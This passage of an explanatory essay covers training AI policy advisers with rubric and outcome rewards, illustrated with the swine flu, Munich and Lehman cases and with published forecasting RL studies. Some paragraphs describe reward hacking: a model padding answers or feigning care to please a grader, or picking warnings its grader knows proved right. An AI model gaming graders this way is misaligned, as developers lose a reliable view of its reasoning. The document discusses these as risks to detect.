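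Here is an invented answer to the swine flu case, written as if in mid-March 1976:

> I recommend making enough vaccine for everyone, but storing it. I put the chance of a swine flu pandemic by next spring at 10%, because the virus infected many recruits at Fort Dix but nobody has found it spreading among people anywhere else. The CDC points out that the vaccine takes two weeks to work and that air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. However, vaccinating 200 million people may cause rare side effects. If doctors confirm 20 linked cases outside New Jersey, I recommend starting vaccination at once, beginning with the elderly and the chronically ill.

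| Item | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and assumptions | 1 | Mentions protection and side effects, but not how much of one is worth how much of the other |
| Options | 1 | Considers storing the vaccine and, briefly, giving it to everyone, but not vaccinating only high-risk groups now |
| Contrary evidence | 1 | Repeats the CDC's best argument, then changes the subject to side effects |
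| Missing information | 0 | Doesn't ask how thoroughly anyone has looked for the virus elsewhere |
| Probabilities | 1 | Gives 10% and a reason, but doesn't use the figure to choose between the options |
| What would change the advice | 2 | Gives a specific trigger and says what to do when it is met |

The answer scores 6 out of 12, although its recommendation is close to the one Neustadt and Fineberg favoured. The adviser might have reached it by luck or by remembering their report. The warning about side effects could also come from foreknowledge, but someone could have given such a general warning in March 1976, so the answer does not fail because of it. A mention of Guillain-Barré syndrome would need more investigation.

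The scores for separate items are more informative than the total. They show that this adviser should have asked how thoroughly anyone had looked for the virus and should have answered the CDC's point about speed. The total may also count one fault several times. Aldag and Fuller describe an attempt to measure the seven symptoms with questionnaires, where statistical analysis reduced the seven to three factors. A developer should check whether the six items vary independently before treating them as separate evidence.

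### Training on process scores

Forecasting researchers have already trained models on rubrics like this one. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) wanted an alternative to outcome rewards, which arrive late and can reinforce lucky guesses. They had people check the reasoning in 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models picked the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't.

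Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the same result could mean that the errors did little harm, which would weaken the case for grading the process at all. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because it uses only 30 questions and a measure that leaves out how confident each forecast was. Their training experiment is a better test.

The 35-billion-parameter model is trained to work in stages. At the end of each stage, it summarises its evidence and current probabilities, discards its raw notes and decides what to look for next. A second model then scores the stage on search, evidence, inference, probability and the accuracy of the summary. Each of these five areas has three criteria, and each criterion is worth up to two points. The reward, which doesn't use the real outcome, is the share of the 30 points earned, so a stage with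 21 points earns 0.7. Any stage with a fabricated fact, leaked outcome or invalid probability earns −1 instead.

The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, much as Turtel and colleagues' method does. PPO compares each answer with a learned estimate of the expected score.

| Version | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
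|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After fine-tuning to work in stages | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |

So a model can become a better forecaster without being rewarded for correct forecasts. On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before the rubric training, from working in stages and learning to do that well. The rubric training then improved the probabilities, but both rubric-trained versions picked the right outcome on one question fewer than the fine-tuned version. The market's prices still scored better, at 0.134.

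How the developer applies the rubric also matters. When Chai and colleagues trained the original model without stages and gave each whole attempt a single score, PPO barely changed its ForecastBench score (0.197) and cut its Polymarket accuracy from 70% to 65%. GRPO improved the ForecastBench score to 0.179. Both versions were also trained without the fine-tuning, so the stages may not explain the whole difference. For policy advice, the closest equivalent to staged scoring would be to score the list of options, the forecasts and the final recommendation separately.

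Training on outcomes alone can also work. *FutureWorld* (2026) rewarded forecasting agents with the negative of their Brier score and reports that their predictions improved over eight days of training. But Chai and colleagues did not compare the rubric with outcome rewards on the same model, and the two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't show which method works better.

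#### Less luck, but more room for bias

Chai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, rubric scores give the same training signal on average as outcomes do, but with less noise. The main condition is that the rubric is calibrated, meaning its score equals the expected outcome given the work so far.

The two policies from the previous section succeed 70% and 60% of the time. Outcome labels score each episode 1 or 0, so telling the policies apart takes about 350 episodes for each. A calibrated rubric would score the first policy's advice 0.70 and the second's 0.60 every time, so one episode for each would be enough.

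But suppose the rubric overrates the worse advice by 0.15 because it is better written. The worse advice then scores higher in every episode, 0.75 to 0.70. With more training, the luck in outcome labels averages out, but the model learns a rubric's mistake more thoroughly.

The obvious way to exploit such a mistake is to appear careful. For example, the swine flu adviser could gain a point by adding a sentence that dismisses a third option it never considered. Models can learn to please a grader this way, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* suggests that consistent reasoning is weak evidence of what produced an answer. Chai and colleagues' models wrote answers 14% to 24% longer after rubric training. The extra length may reflect better thinking, but a developer should check that the grader isn't just rewarding length.

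Altered case files can expose an adviser that relies on memory, and they are also a better test of whether it reasons carefully. If a new version reports a second outbreak, the adviser's estimated probability of a pandemic should rise. If the developer removes the evidence that the adviser called decisive, its recommendation should become less confident. An adviser that gives the same probabilities and paragraph of doubts each time is following a template, and the developer can lower its process score.

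The model that grades the adviser may have learned from its training data how a historical episode ended, even if the prompt leaves it out. It may then give more credit for contrary evidence that proved correct than for equally reasonable doubts that did not. An adviser that has also learned the ending can raise its score by choosing the warnings that proved correct. Obscure or disguised cases reduce the risk.

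#### Using both scores

No published forecasting agent appears to have been trained on both a rubric and outcomes. For policy advice, it would be sensible to give the recommendation a process score and the dated forecasts a Brier score. The Brier score would reward the adviser for being right, and not just for appearing careful, while the process score would cover recommendations that no government tried.

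The developer can also use outcomes to test the rubric, by checking over many episodes whether advisers who score well on an item, such as contrary evidence, also make more accurate forecasts. If the true correlation is 0.3, it takes about 85 independent episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and if it is 0.2, about 194. A developer with that many episodes can rewrite or drop items that show no relationship with accuracy. The item on objectives is an exception, because an adviser can forecast perfectly and still be unclear about what the government wants.

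## When historians disagree about the decision

A process score shows whether an adviser reasoned carefully, but a careful adviser can still recommend the wrong course. Historians judge the decision itself, often with more documents than the decision-makers saw, so their verdicts are an obvious source of grades. But historians have disagreed for decades about some of the best-documented decisions. A developer has to find out what they disagree about before using a verdict as a label.

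### Munich, 1938

In September 1938, Adolf Hitler threatened to invade Czechoslovakia over its German-speaking borderlands. At Munich at the end of that month, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain and his French counterpart agreed to let Germany take them. Hitler seized the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, and Britain went to war with Germany over Poland that September.

Winston Churchill wrote in 1948 that Britain, France and the Soviet Union could "easily" have stopped Hitler in 1938. The historian G. C. Peden traces the later debate in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*. Keith Robbins argued in 1968 that Chamberlain was not naive about Germany and that his mix of concessions and rearmament was appropriate. In the 1980s, David Dilks and John Charmley also presented the policy as rational. Keith Middlemas and Sidney Aster used much the same archives and condemned it. Zara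 Steiner accepted that Chamberlain's strategic problems were severe, but thought he had fatally misread Hitler's character. Alastair Parker took a middle position, arguing that circumstances restricted Chamberlain's options but that he chose conciliation whenever he had a choice.

A common defence of Chamberlain is that he bought time to rearm. This combines a claim about what he intended with a claim about what the delay achieved.

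The political scientists Ripsman and Levy argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) that British leaders understood the Nazi threat, expected a war and intended to postpone it until the military balance improved. Three other scholars debated this reading with them in *Correspondence* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009). The historian Tim Bouverie, in History Hit's *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?* (2019), objects that people at the time did not make this argument, and that Chamberlain refused to speed up rearmament after he returned from Munich.

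The figures on the effect of the delay mostly support the critics. *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022) collects them from several military historians.

| | Autumn 1938 | Summer 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| German armoured (panzer) divisions | 3 | 6 |
| French to German divisions on the western front | 5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Divisions in Britain's expeditionary force | 2 | 4 |

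Over the same period, the number of German military aircraft grew by 179% and the number of British ones by 91%. The military historian Williamson Murray (2014) adds that Germany gained Czech arms factories, raw materials and tanks, and that three of the ten panzer divisions that invaded France in 1940 used Czech tanks. In 1938, the German air force could not have launched a major bombing campaign against Britain from bases in Germany. Murray also thinks Britain used the extra year badly. After Munich, the cabinet ordered more fighters only by extending a two-year contract to three years, without raising the rate of production.

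Chamberlain's defenders can reply that the Royal Air Force won the Battle of Britain in 1940 with aircraft his government had ordered. This is true but doesn't contradict Murray, because Britain could improve its defences while Germany gained more. It is harder to say whether a war in 1938 would have gone better. HistoryNet points out that neither Britain nor France had the forces for a decisive attack on Germany at any time from 1936 to 1939. Murray expects that France would have attacked very little, and concedes that nobody can predict what Poland and the Soviet Union would have done.

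Both sides could agree on one fault in how the cabinet decided. The minister Oliver Stanley asked what the military position would be if Britain gave up Czechoslovakia and had to fight a year later. According to Murray, he asked so late that the chiefs of staff never finished a study, and the cabinet never discussed it. Pischedda calls this competition neglect, which means concentrating on one's own strength while paying too little attention to the opponent's. A grader can take marks off an adviser for the same omission without deciding whether the agreement was a mistake. The developer can also ask the adviser to forecast how the ratio of French to German divisions will change in a year if Britain accepts Hitler's demands. Britain did accept them, so the answer is known.

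### Lehman Brothers, 2008

Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest American investment bank, ran out of cash in September 2008 after it lost money on property and its short-term lenders then withdrew. Officials spent the weekend of 13 and 14 September looking for a buyer. The British bank Barclays came close to a deal, but it could not guarantee Lehman's obligations without a shareholder vote, which would have taken at least a month. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, and many economists believe the bankruptcy made the financial crisis much worse.

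The Federal Reserve had made an emergency loan to save the investment bank Bear Stearns in March, and it rescued the insurer AIG the day after Lehman failed. The law let the Fed lend to such firms in an emergency if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank making it. Fed officials say Lehman did not have enough collateral.

In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, the economist Laurence Ball (2016) disputes this with figures from Lehman's accounts and two official investigations. Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion. Other financial firms thought it had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would leave it between $2 billion short and $13 billion in surplus. But a secured loan depends on collateral, and $115 billion of the liabilities were unsecured debts not due for at least a year. Even if every other creditor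 had demanded repayment at once, Lehman would have needed about 570 − 115 = $455 billion, and it had about $570 billion of assets to pledge. On those figures, the Fed would have lost money only if the assets had fetched less than 80% of their estimated value.

Ball's more realistic estimate is that Lehman needed $88 billion to stay open for weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending programme accepted.

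Ball also found no sign that officials discussed legal barriers before the bankruptcy. Eight days after it, the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the government had declined to commit public money partly because investors had had time to prepare. On 7 October, he said for the first time that the collateral was inadequate. An official inquiry later asked him how large the shortfall was, and he did not provide a figure. Ball concludes that the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, made the decision under political pressure not to bail out another bank, and that officials underestimated the damage.

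The officials defended themselves in a 2018 interview with Marketplace. Bernanke said that "it wasn't a choice", because there was no buyer, Congress had not yet provided money to put capital into banks, and a temporary loan only helps a firm that is fundamentally viable. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008, also stressed that their tools were weak and that there was no strong buyer. Paulson argued that if Bank of America had bought Lehman, it would not have bought Merrill Lynch, whose failure would have done more harm. He also thought the shock of Lehman's failure helped persuade Congress to grant emergency powers.

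The three general counsels who advised the Fed's board, the New York Fed and the Treasury give a fuller legal defence in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government’s Response* (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, 2018). They read the law as requiring a reasonable belief that the borrower would repay in full. They argue that Lehman needed an open-ended guarantee until Barclays' shareholders voted, and that firms that examined Lehman's accounts that weekend had found large losses. Ball defends a limited loan, so the two sides are partly judging different options. The lawyers also reject a loan large enough to keep Lehman running, but they give no figure for the shortfall.

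The gaps in the record do not prove that officials ignored the law. In Brookings' *Ten years after the financial crisis* (2018), Paulson says that on the day Lehman failed, he hid the limits of the government's powers because admitting them would have brought down Morgan Stanley. Bernanke may have had a similar reason for his testimony the following week. According to PBS, New York Fed staff said they reported their findings on Lehman orally because the general counsel told them there was no time for a written analysis.

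But Ball's collateral figures don't depend on those gaps. His case that the Fed could have made a well-secured loan is better documented than the case against it. It is much less clear whether the loan would have helped. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts both that Lehman was solvent and that lending to it would have limited the crisis.

### What the disputes are about

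Historians who give opposite verdicts on a decision may agree about most of the facts. Sorting their disagreements by kind shows which ones further research could resolve.

| Kind of dispute | Munich | Lehman | What new archives can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record shows | Did Chamberlain mean to buy time? | Did officials check the collateral before refusing to lend? | Often settle it |
| What an untaken option would have brought | Would a war in 1938 have gone better? | Would a loan have limited the crisis? | Narrow the range of plausible answers |
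| Which values count | Was peace worth giving away another country's territory? | Was stability worth rescuing a reckless bank? | Very little |
| Whether to judge by knowledge then or now | Should Chamberlain have doubted the forecasts of bombing? | Should officials have foreseen the damage? | Show what people knew, but not which standard to use |

Peden attributes many of the differences over appeasement to assumptions about what other policies would have achieved. One such policy was an alliance with the Soviet Union. Parker still thought in 2000 that there was too little evidence of Stalin's intentions, but Michael Jabara Carley, who worked in the Moscow archives, had no doubt that Britain and France could have made the alliance in the summer of 1939. Even if Carley is right, the Soviet documents can't show whether Hitler would have backed down.

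Disputes about values can look like disputes about evidence. According to Peden, most of Chamberlain's recent critics have focused on the immorality of appeasement, and his defenders on strategic choices. A critic could accept every figure the defenders give and still condemn the Munich agreement.

Historians can reach opposite verdicts on a decision depending on whether they judge it by what was known at the time or by what is known now. In 1937 the British Air Staff estimated that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people, or 10,000 a day. In the last four months of 1940, bombing killed 23,767, or about 200 a day. A minister who believed the estimate had a much stronger reason to avoid war than the real danger justified.

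The decision date matters here too. Murray quotes a more confident paper from about a week before the Munich agreement, in which the chiefs of staff said they expected to win in the end.

The Lehman case also involves a dispute about what a law means. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* describes two scholars who read the same clause differently. One argues that it gave the Fed such broad discretion that the supposed legal barrier was "pure spin", while Philip Wallach finds it ambiguous and sides with the Fed's lawyers. Both already have the text, so more documents from that weekend would not settle the question.

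#### When the files opened

The appeasement debate is also the closest example of archives changing a prevailing verdict. Few historians challenged Churchill's account until A. J. P. Taylor attacked it in 1961. Robbins then drew on published selections from the British and German archives. A 1967 law cut the normal closure period for British government files from fifty years to thirty, which suddenly opened the papers of the cabinet, the Treasury and the defence departments. These papers showed how far economic limits had shaped rearmament, and by the 1980s a substantial school of historians defended Chamberlain.

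Taylor and Robbins published before most historians could have used the files, so the files did not start this change, and they did not end the argument either. They most clearly affected the narrower charge, made by three journalists in the 1940 bestseller *Guilty Men*, that Chamberlain had failed to rearm adequately. Even Parker, who criticised Chamberlain severely in 1993, rejected the claim that he had recklessly neglected rearmament.

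Each historian's verdict in a training set needs a date and a note of which archives the historian could use. The developer should also record whether later evidence affects only the judgment made in hindsight or also the judgment based on what the decision-makers knew at the time. The discovery of the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, for example, affects only the judgment made in hindsight.

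### Turning verdicts into labels

Developers who train models to recognise offensive comments have a similar problem, because people disagree about what is offensive. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) distinguishes between a single aggregated label (usually the majority's), separate labels for each rater, and soft labels, which give each answer a probability. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends soft labels, particularly where disagreement can be legitimate. For historical decisions, a developer has at least five choices.

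| Method | Label if six of ten historians say "mistaken" | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Drop disputed episodes | None | How to handle clear cases |
| Take the majority | "Mistaken" | The prevailing view, without the doubt |
| Keep the full split | 60% "mistaken" | How divided historians are |
| Label each standard separately | For example, "defensible then, mistaken in hindsight" | How the verdict depends on the standard |
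| Grade the account of the dispute | A score for fairness | How to explain the arguments, perhaps without choosing |

Dropping disputed episodes removes many of the decisions that had serious drawbacks either way, which are the ones leaders most need advice about. It also favours neglected episodes, since a decision that only one historian has studied can't be in dispute.

The majority label is the same for a 6–4 split as for a unanimous verdict, and it can change with the choice of panel. Suppose 60% of all historians call a decision a mistake. A randomly chosen panel of ten would then have a majority for "mistaken" 63% of the time, a tie 20% and a majority the other way 17%.

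An adviser trained on the majority label for Munich, "mistaken", may also learn to treat every concession as another Munich. Leaders already have this habit. Jeffrey Record, who has written on how American presidents use historical analogies, argues that no event has had more influence than Munich on American decisions to use force since the Second World War.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for keeping the full split of answers when raters systematically disagree, because it describes them better than any single vote and models trained on it tend to state more accurate probabilities. But *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports more limited benefits for models trained to detect sexism in Arabic comments. Training on the split, or "soft labels", had more effect on which comments the models and raters agreed on than on how closely they agreed overall. The models were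 also only slightly better than a simple word-counting baseline at predicting which comments people would disagree about. An adviser trained on historians' splits might likewise fail to recognise which new decisions will be controversial.

Separate labels preserve more of the reasons for disagreement than a single combined label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped raters who tended to agree and trained a model on each group's labels. This worked better than using majority labels or modelling each rater alone. However, few historians have judged enough of the same episodes for a developer to find such groups statistically. Writing the standard of judgement into the question is more practical. For example, a developer could ask whether the Munich agreement was defensible given what the cabinet had been told by 28 September 1938.

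Grading an adviser on its account of the historians' dispute works only as a separate exercise, because the dispute began after the decision. An adviser that describes it in answer to a case file has used foreknowledge. When answering the case file, the adviser can set out the disagreements among officials at the time and name the assumption its advice depends on. It should still have to recommend something, or training will teach it to summarise arguments and leave the decision to others.

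### An example with ten historians

Suppose six of ten historians call a decision mistaken and four call it defensible. The developer asks the model for the probability p that a historian drawn at random from the ten will say "mistaken". By the formula given earlier, the expected Brier score is (p − 0.6)² + 0.24, so the best forecast is 0.6.

| Forecast that the historian says "mistaken" | Expected Brier score |
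|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.40 |

The remaining 0.24 comes from the historians' disagreement, and no forecast can remove it. If all ten agreed, the best possible score would be 0. A developer who compares average scores on disputed and undisputed episodes should first subtract each episode's best possible score. Otherwise, the model will look worse on disputed episodes even when its forecasts are perfect.

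The table also shows that the lesson is weak, since a model that always outputs 50% scores only 0.01 worse than the best forecast. Ten historians are a small sample. If they were drawn at random from the profession, the share of all historians who would say "mistaken" could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

#### What the 0.6 means

The figure of 0.6 is the share of historians who call the decision mistaken, not the probability that it was. If all ten historians on the panel think there is a 55% chance that the decision was a mistake, and each has to choose, all ten will say "mistaken". The soft label will then be 1.0, although nobody is more than 55% sure. The historians have also read the same documents and one another's books, so their ten votes provide much less evidence than ten independent votes would.

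The adviser also cannot use the 0.6 in a cost-benefit calculation like the one for the swine flu vaccine, because that calculation requires the probability of an event, such as a pandemic or a war.

A single split can also hide several different ones. The votes below are invented, and the panel is the same ten historians judging Munich.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Was the agreement a mistake? | 6 | 4 |
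| Did the delay leave Germany relatively stronger? | 9 | 1 |
| Could the cabinet have foreseen this in September 1938? | 5 | 5 |
| Was it wrong to give up the territory, whatever the military result? | 4 | 6 |

The model would learn very little of this from the overall vote. There is measurable evidence about relative strength, so the developer can replace the historians' votes on that question with a dated forecast and an outcome label. Judging what the cabinet could have foreseen requires a close reading of the files. The question about giving up territory concerns values, so the most accurate label is the split among the historians.

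#### Why the split should not reward a recommendation

A soft label preserves historians' disagreement only when the model states a probability. Suppose the developer rewards each recommendation by the share of historians who support it, so that refusing Hitler's demands gets a reward of 0.6 and accepting them gets 0.4. A model trained to maximize average reward should recommend refusal every time, as it would if the label were the majority verdict.

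In the idealised version of reinforcement learning described earlier, a model that starts by recommending each course half the time will recommend refusal 55% of the time if the training strength β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 20. It is safer to have the model forecast the historians' split as a separate task and to grade its recommendations with a process score.

### Choosing the raters

The label also depends on who is on the panel. The New York Review of Books reviewed two books on the same crisis together. Bouverie's draws on British politics, personal papers and the press, while P. E. Caquet's follows the months before Munich from the Czechoslovak perspective, which other historians had relatively neglected. A panel of British historians might mainly consider whether the agreement helped Britain. The developer should include historians of every country the decision seriously affected,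 and ask each one whose interests they considered in reaching their verdict.

Some of the best-informed authors are also defending themselves or their friends. Churchill wrote the most influential account of his own disagreement with Chamberlain. Chamberlain's family commissioned his first major biography from an Oxford historian with Conservative leanings, while the attack on him in *Guilty Men* came from the left. Thomas Baxter, one of the lawyers who defend the Lehman decision, was the official who told Lehman's executives that the firm had to go into bankruptcy, according to Ball. Such authors are valuable witnesses to what happened, but the developer should not count their verdicts as independent.

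But choosing neutral scholars will not produce agreement. *David French. Deterrence, Coercion, and Appeasement*, Beiriger's joint review of French's book and Peden's, describes two established historians who cover much of the same ground. French is more critical of Chamberlain and thinks he did not know how to use Britain's power, while Peden gives more weight to the limits on Chamberlain's choices. Beiriger also notes that we know how Chamberlain's policy turned out but will never know whether Churchill's would have worked.

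All of these historians know that war came in 1939, and a larger panel does not remove a bias that its members share. Suppose four historians in ten would have called the agreement a mistake even without knowing what followed, and another two call it one because of hindsight bias. A panel of ten will split 6–4, and a panel of a hundred will split about 60–40, which is a more precise estimate of the same biased opinion.

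Blind grading would avoid this, but an expert on the 1930s would probably recognise the Munich crisis from the events, even if the case file changed the names. No published study appears to have measured how often historians recognise disguised cases. A developer could recruit experts on other periods, ask them after grading whether they recognised the case, and exclude the grades of those who did.

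Narrower questions are easier to grade blind. For Lehman, the developer could halve every figure and describe an unnamed firm that needs $44 billion and has $65.5 billion of eligible assets. An expert in secured lending could then judge whether a central bank should expect full repayment. The expert might still suspect the firm was Lehman, but could base the judgment on the ratio of assets to funding needed and the quality of those assets, rather than on a general verdict on the crisis.

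Experts from other fields may miss things that specialists would notice. Murray suspects that the British chiefs of staff made their 1938 forecasts too gloomy in order to win more money for defence. A historian of the period would allow for that, but a blind grader would probably take the forecasts at face value. If officials at the time had reason to suspect the exaggeration, a specialist should add that reason to the case file before anyone grades the advice.

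## Training on the episodes and testing the result

Once a developer has the case files and a way to grade the answers, they can train the model with reinforcement learning. The closest published experiments use recent forecasting questions instead of historical decisions, but they give some idea of how much a model can learn from outcomes and how the training can fail.

### What models have learned from outcomes

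In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they chose a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, so forecasts with smaller errors received higher rewards. They later added 100,000 software-generated questions. The model saw each question only once, because repeated training on the same questions taught it the answers instead of how to forecast.

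In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model and far fewer questions. One of their tests used 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also trained its model to search for evidence. The model could make up to three web searches per question and read pages and economic data, while filters removed material from after the forecast date.

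The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The questions differ, so scores are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Experiment | Training questions | Test questions | Trained model | Comparison model | Market prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | 110,000 | 1,265 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) | 0.151 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 293 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | not reported |
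| *Do Your Own Research* | 2,113 | 265 | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |

Training clearly helped in the first two experiments. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.215 and the model in *Future-as-Label* scored 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained *Future-as-Label* model only improved its score to 0.239. Training also cut that model's average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 22 percentage points to 10. Some of this gain may come from learning how often such events happen, rather than from reading the evidence better.

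The third result is weaker than it looks. Afifi and colleagues report that their model finished ahead of four leading models, but a forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten all five. A lead of 0.002 on 265 questions is also too small to mean much. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues kept only those the market had priced between 10% and 90%. The training did lead the model to answer nearly every question instead of 79%, and its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely.

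One of their transcripts shows that a single good score can be weak evidence of good reasoning. The model was asked, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. At its fifth step, it listed the evidence it had found, which concerned Trump's first term and the 2024 campaign, but omitted the war that the United States had begun against Iran that February. It forecast a 20% chance of a meeting. None took place, so the forecast received an excellent score of 0.04.

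Afifi and colleagues hid the market price during training because every model given the price produced forecasts close to the market's. A historical case file can create the same problem if it includes an intelligence agency's probability. The model may learn to copy the agency's estimate, and will then be of little use to a government whose agencies are wrong. A developer could remove such figures from some of the files and compare the results.

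#### A scoring error that produces overconfidence

A small technical choice can ruin the probabilities. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the program compares a forecast of 90% with one of 100%. The 100% forecast scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't. The 90% forecast therefore scores better on average, because the rare loss outweighs the frequent small gains.

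The standard version of GRPO, which compares several answers to one question, also divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in the group. With two forecasts, this makes every win and every loss the same size. The bolder forecast then gains nine times out of ten and loses the same amount the other time, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

In the 2025 experiment, 39.3% of the forecasts from the model trained this way were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish, and the researchers had to add penalties for that. An adviser that made such extreme forecasts would be dangerous in a crisis, because if it put the chance of a disaster at zero, no estimate of the damage, however large, could justify a precaution.

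### Grading several dates with one outcome

Historical episodes are scarce, so a developer will want to use each one more than once. Ye and colleagues did this in AlphaBet by asking for forecasts of the same event as of several dates, using only the news available by each date. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks.

For the missile crisis, an adviser might forecast whether Moscow would agree to remove its missiles by the end of November, giving a probability of 30% on 16 October, 50% on 20 October and 60% on 27 October. Moscow agreed, so the scores are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.16. Training compares each forecast only with others for the same date, so the adviser is not penalised for knowing less on 16 October. On every date, the adviser gets the best expected score by giving the probability that the evidence so far supports.

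Ye and colleagues compared training on several dates per event with training on one. Many of their questions had several possible answers, and their version of the Brier score adds up the errors on every answer, so scores are higher than for yes-or-no questions. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers scored 0.771. The untrained model scored 0.731, the model trained on single dates 0.668, and the model trained on several dates 0.626. Training on several dates instead of one improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the question closed, but by 0.017 in the last three days. This is encouraging for policy advice, which is most useful early.

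They also measured the effects of finding evidence and judging it separately. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's forecasts were better by about 0.06. Giving a model the articles found by the trained model, rather than those found by the untrained one, improved its forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016. An adviser that works from a finished case file would miss only the smaller benefit, which comes from finding better evidence.

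Adding dates to an episode does not add outcomes, however. If an outcome was a fluke, it misleads the model on every date in that episode. Suppose a developer has 100 episodes with four dates each, and the effects of luck on any two dates in the same episode have a correlation of 0.8. The 400 cases then carry about as much information as 118 independent ones (400/(1 + 3 × 0.8)).

#### Why better forecasts may not mean better advice

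In all these experiments, the model estimated probabilities for questions somebody else had chosen, but an adviser also has to work out which events matter and what the government could do. Most of the questions closed within days, weeks or a few months, and some were trivial, such as whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in front of the press. Forecasters on Polymarket rarely influence the events they forecast, whereas a government's choice may change what its opponent does next. In the Freeciv experiment described earlier, the model that best forecast the undisturbed game gave advice that lowered the player's score.

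*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in the environment that AlphaBet uses for training, and all 12 still forecast less accurately than the people betting on these markets. The best model scored 0.546 and the market scored 0.498, where lower is better.

### Keeping probabilities apart from costs

A developer can use outcomes to train the adviser's probability estimates and let the government state the costs. The threshold rule described earlier then determines the recommendation.

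Models often misapply this rule. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested six small models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on cases from 20 public datasets. The researchers first asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence and the costs of each mistake, then asked for a probability and a decision.

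One case concerned a student who had passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary support would cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout would cost 1,000, so the college should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. When the untrained models answered cases like this directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities they gave by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond the usual variation between answers, although the evidence was the same.

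The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own original probability and the action that followed from it. After training with written-out calculations, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs took a familiar form, such as insurance or a bet. They made more mistakes with unfamiliar forms, so a developer should describe costs in many ways during training.

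Governments seldom state their costs so neatly, and an adviser should notice when one is missing. In another part of the study, the researchers replaced a cost with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as one on how many minutes the intervention takes. When answering directly, untrained models correctly identified which cost was missing, or that none was, in 11% to 43% of cases, and trained models did so in 85% to 99.7%. For five of the six models, the best arrangement used two specialists, one that checked whether the costs were complete and another that decided only the complete cases.

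This training makes a model's decisions consistent with its probability estimates, even when those estimates are wrong. A model that wrongly puts the chance of an attack at 80% and mobilises passes the test. The simple threshold also assumes that the decision does not affect the probability of an attack. Mobilising may deter or provoke an attack, so the adviser needs a separate probability for each option, but the historical record shows the outcome of only the option that was chosen.

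### How the training can go wrong

#### Too few episodes

Afifi and colleagues used 64 questions for each adjustment of their model, which gave them 33 adjustments from one pass through the data. At that rate, the 512 international crises since 1918 would allow only eight. A developer could get more adjustments by repeating the crises, but the earlier model learned the answers through repetition. The earlier arithmetic on luck also showed that a few hundred outcomes are too few to distinguish policies with similar success rates.

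It would make sense to train the model first on thousands of recent forecasting questions and then briefly on historical episodes, where it practises turning forecasts into advice. Nobody appears to have tested whether the skill carries over.

Related episodes make the shortage worse. Many Cold War crises involved the same two governments and often the same leaders. A model could improve its score on them by learning that Moscow usually backs down, but that would help little in a dispute between India and Pakistan.

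#### Slogans and analogies

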